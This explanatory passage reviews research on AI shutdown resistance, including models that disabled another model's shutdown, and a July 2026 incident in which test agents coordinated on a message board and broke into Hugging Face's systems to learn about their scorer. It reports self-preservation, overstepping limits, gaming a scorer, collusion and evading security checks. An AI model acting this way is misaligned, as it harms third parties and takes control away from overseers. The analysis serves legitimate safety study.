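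BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication of both teams' work. Its author concluded that apparent alignment failures sometimes have mundane causes. But the replication lasted only one week, used Palisade's original, less strict measure of resistance, and didn't try other ways of shutting the models down.

Thorstad adds that the experiment covers a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained when instructions were clear. He takes the results for the other twelve models as possible evidence against widespread resistance. That caution seems right for predicting catastrophes. But the experiment shows that a model can work around its own shutdown for the sake of a task as trivial as a few maths problems.

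### Protecting other models

Later work casts some doubt on the idea that models resist only when a prompt stresses their task, though Fortune (2026) describes a Google DeepMind finding that supports it. When prompts did not emphasise the model's goal, the risk of scheming or sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

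But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models would also protect each other. One of the researchers, Dawn Song, told Fortune that their prompts contained no such language. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials where the two had a history of friendly interaction.

This looks more like a value leak than the maths experiment does, because the other model's survival wasn't the task. But the model might instead expect a friendly partner to be useful later, or might be imitating the loyalty people show in the stories it learned from. Such imitation could be strong in this scenario and absent in most others, so the 99.7% doesn't measure how much weight the model gives to its partner's survival in general.

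### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had been assigned the bounded task of showing, in a closed test environment, that it could exploit a particular flaw in a particular program. Software would then score its attempt.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents did and why. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, set up a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.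 Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope, whereas Fortune (2026) had earlier written that they were "just completing a task" and might not even have thought of it as cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, but found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task. Misread instructions therefore explain this incident less well than they explain the shutdown results.

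### What the agents appeared to want

METR used AI systems to label the motives that 100 agents expressed in their reasoning as they joined the attack. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
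| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These motives mostly suggest a dependence leak, because most of them concern things outside the task that could affect an agent's score. Most of the agents that used the message board couldn't complete their tasks as intended. Within hours they had found another way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they got them. They attacked a real company largely to find out how to pass this check, which OpenAI had never included.

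Their attempts at concealment were similarly narrow. METR found that agents often reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer or evading automated security checks, but only rarely about hiding from people. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found none in which an agent tried to tell people what was happening, and only three to six in which one considered it. One reason agents gave for not reporting it was that this wasn't their task, and a local goal wouldn't have given them a reason to do so.

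Some of the agents' behavior is harder to explain as an attempt to raise their own scores. They often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Before finishing, some left behind programs that would later send other agents information about the scorer. One reasoned that leaving the program would be altruistic, even though it wouldn't see the result. An agent that cared only about its own episode would have no reason to leave such a program.

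Agents seem to have been willing to sacrifice more when they had less left to lose. A few tried to recruit others to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own attempts. They targeted agents with little computing budget left and pressed those that expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One agent still had a large budget but observed that its utility might already be "near zero" and called the sacrifice rational. Like the agent with a spare hour, it had little to lose by acting on even a weak concern for others.

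Another agent had more to lose and decided differently. It had prepared to interfere with its own scoring in a way that might have taught the other agents something. It abandoned the plan minutes before submitting because it judged that the interference would help in less than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of making it fail its task. Both agents behaved as the simple comparison of possible gains and losses predicts, but they are only two of more than a thousand, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences its choice.

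The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and they didn't have time to check the motive labels in detail. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they disclosed any removals important to their conclusions.

### How training may have contributed

OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces much of the behaviour to training. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its tools provided no way to set one. It gained control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model. If training rewards an agent for going outside its task whenever the task is difficult, it teaches the agent to use the link between its score and the outside world.

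Task difficulty also mattered in the incident. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal evaluations, 198 (about 22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent's chance of joining could also rise with the amount of reasoning it did. An agent gains little from cheating when it can get a good score honestly, but cheating is the only way to succeed at an impossible task.

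OpenAI also found a link between episodes that developers had meant to keep separate. From May 2026, agents in training left notes in shared software that other agents later found, and training reinforced this improvised communication. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began as a generalisation from exercises where agents were meant to cooperate. The agents' apparent concern for their peers could therefore be a habit that training had rewarded. The case resembles the hidden incentives that Krueger and colleagues studied, although these agents could describe what they were doing and why.

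Carlsmith distinguishes between "clean" and "messy" goals. A system with a clean goal has a separate part that specifies what it wants, and the rest of the system works out how to get it. A system with messy goals has habits and impulses that together look like the pursuit of a goal, as when someone takes a biscuit on the way past the jar without deciding to. If the agents were messy, there may be no fact about how much weight they gave to outcomes outside the task. They might simply have had habits of exploring when stuck and cooperating when they met other agents.

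Instructions and setup also had a large effect on this behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models could become more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside the task when run with the software and system prompt from its public products. That prompt encourages models to stay within bounds. METR's findings suggest that many agents had already identified the boundaries, so the prompt probably changed how far they complied with them.

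If the same reduction had applied in July, about 7 agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. But the agents influenced one another. METR looked at 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began to spread quickly, and over 90% of them soon joined. When thousands of agents can communicate, a few that start an attack might be enough to draw in others that wouldn't have started one themselves.

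The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies and wants investigators to establish which motives drove the worst ones and how training produced those motives. For the Hugging Face incident, investigators could run the main model again with solvable tasks, with no score, or with its own work already finished, and see which changes kept it within its task. But METR had no access to that model, and OpenAI said its researchers no longer had access either.
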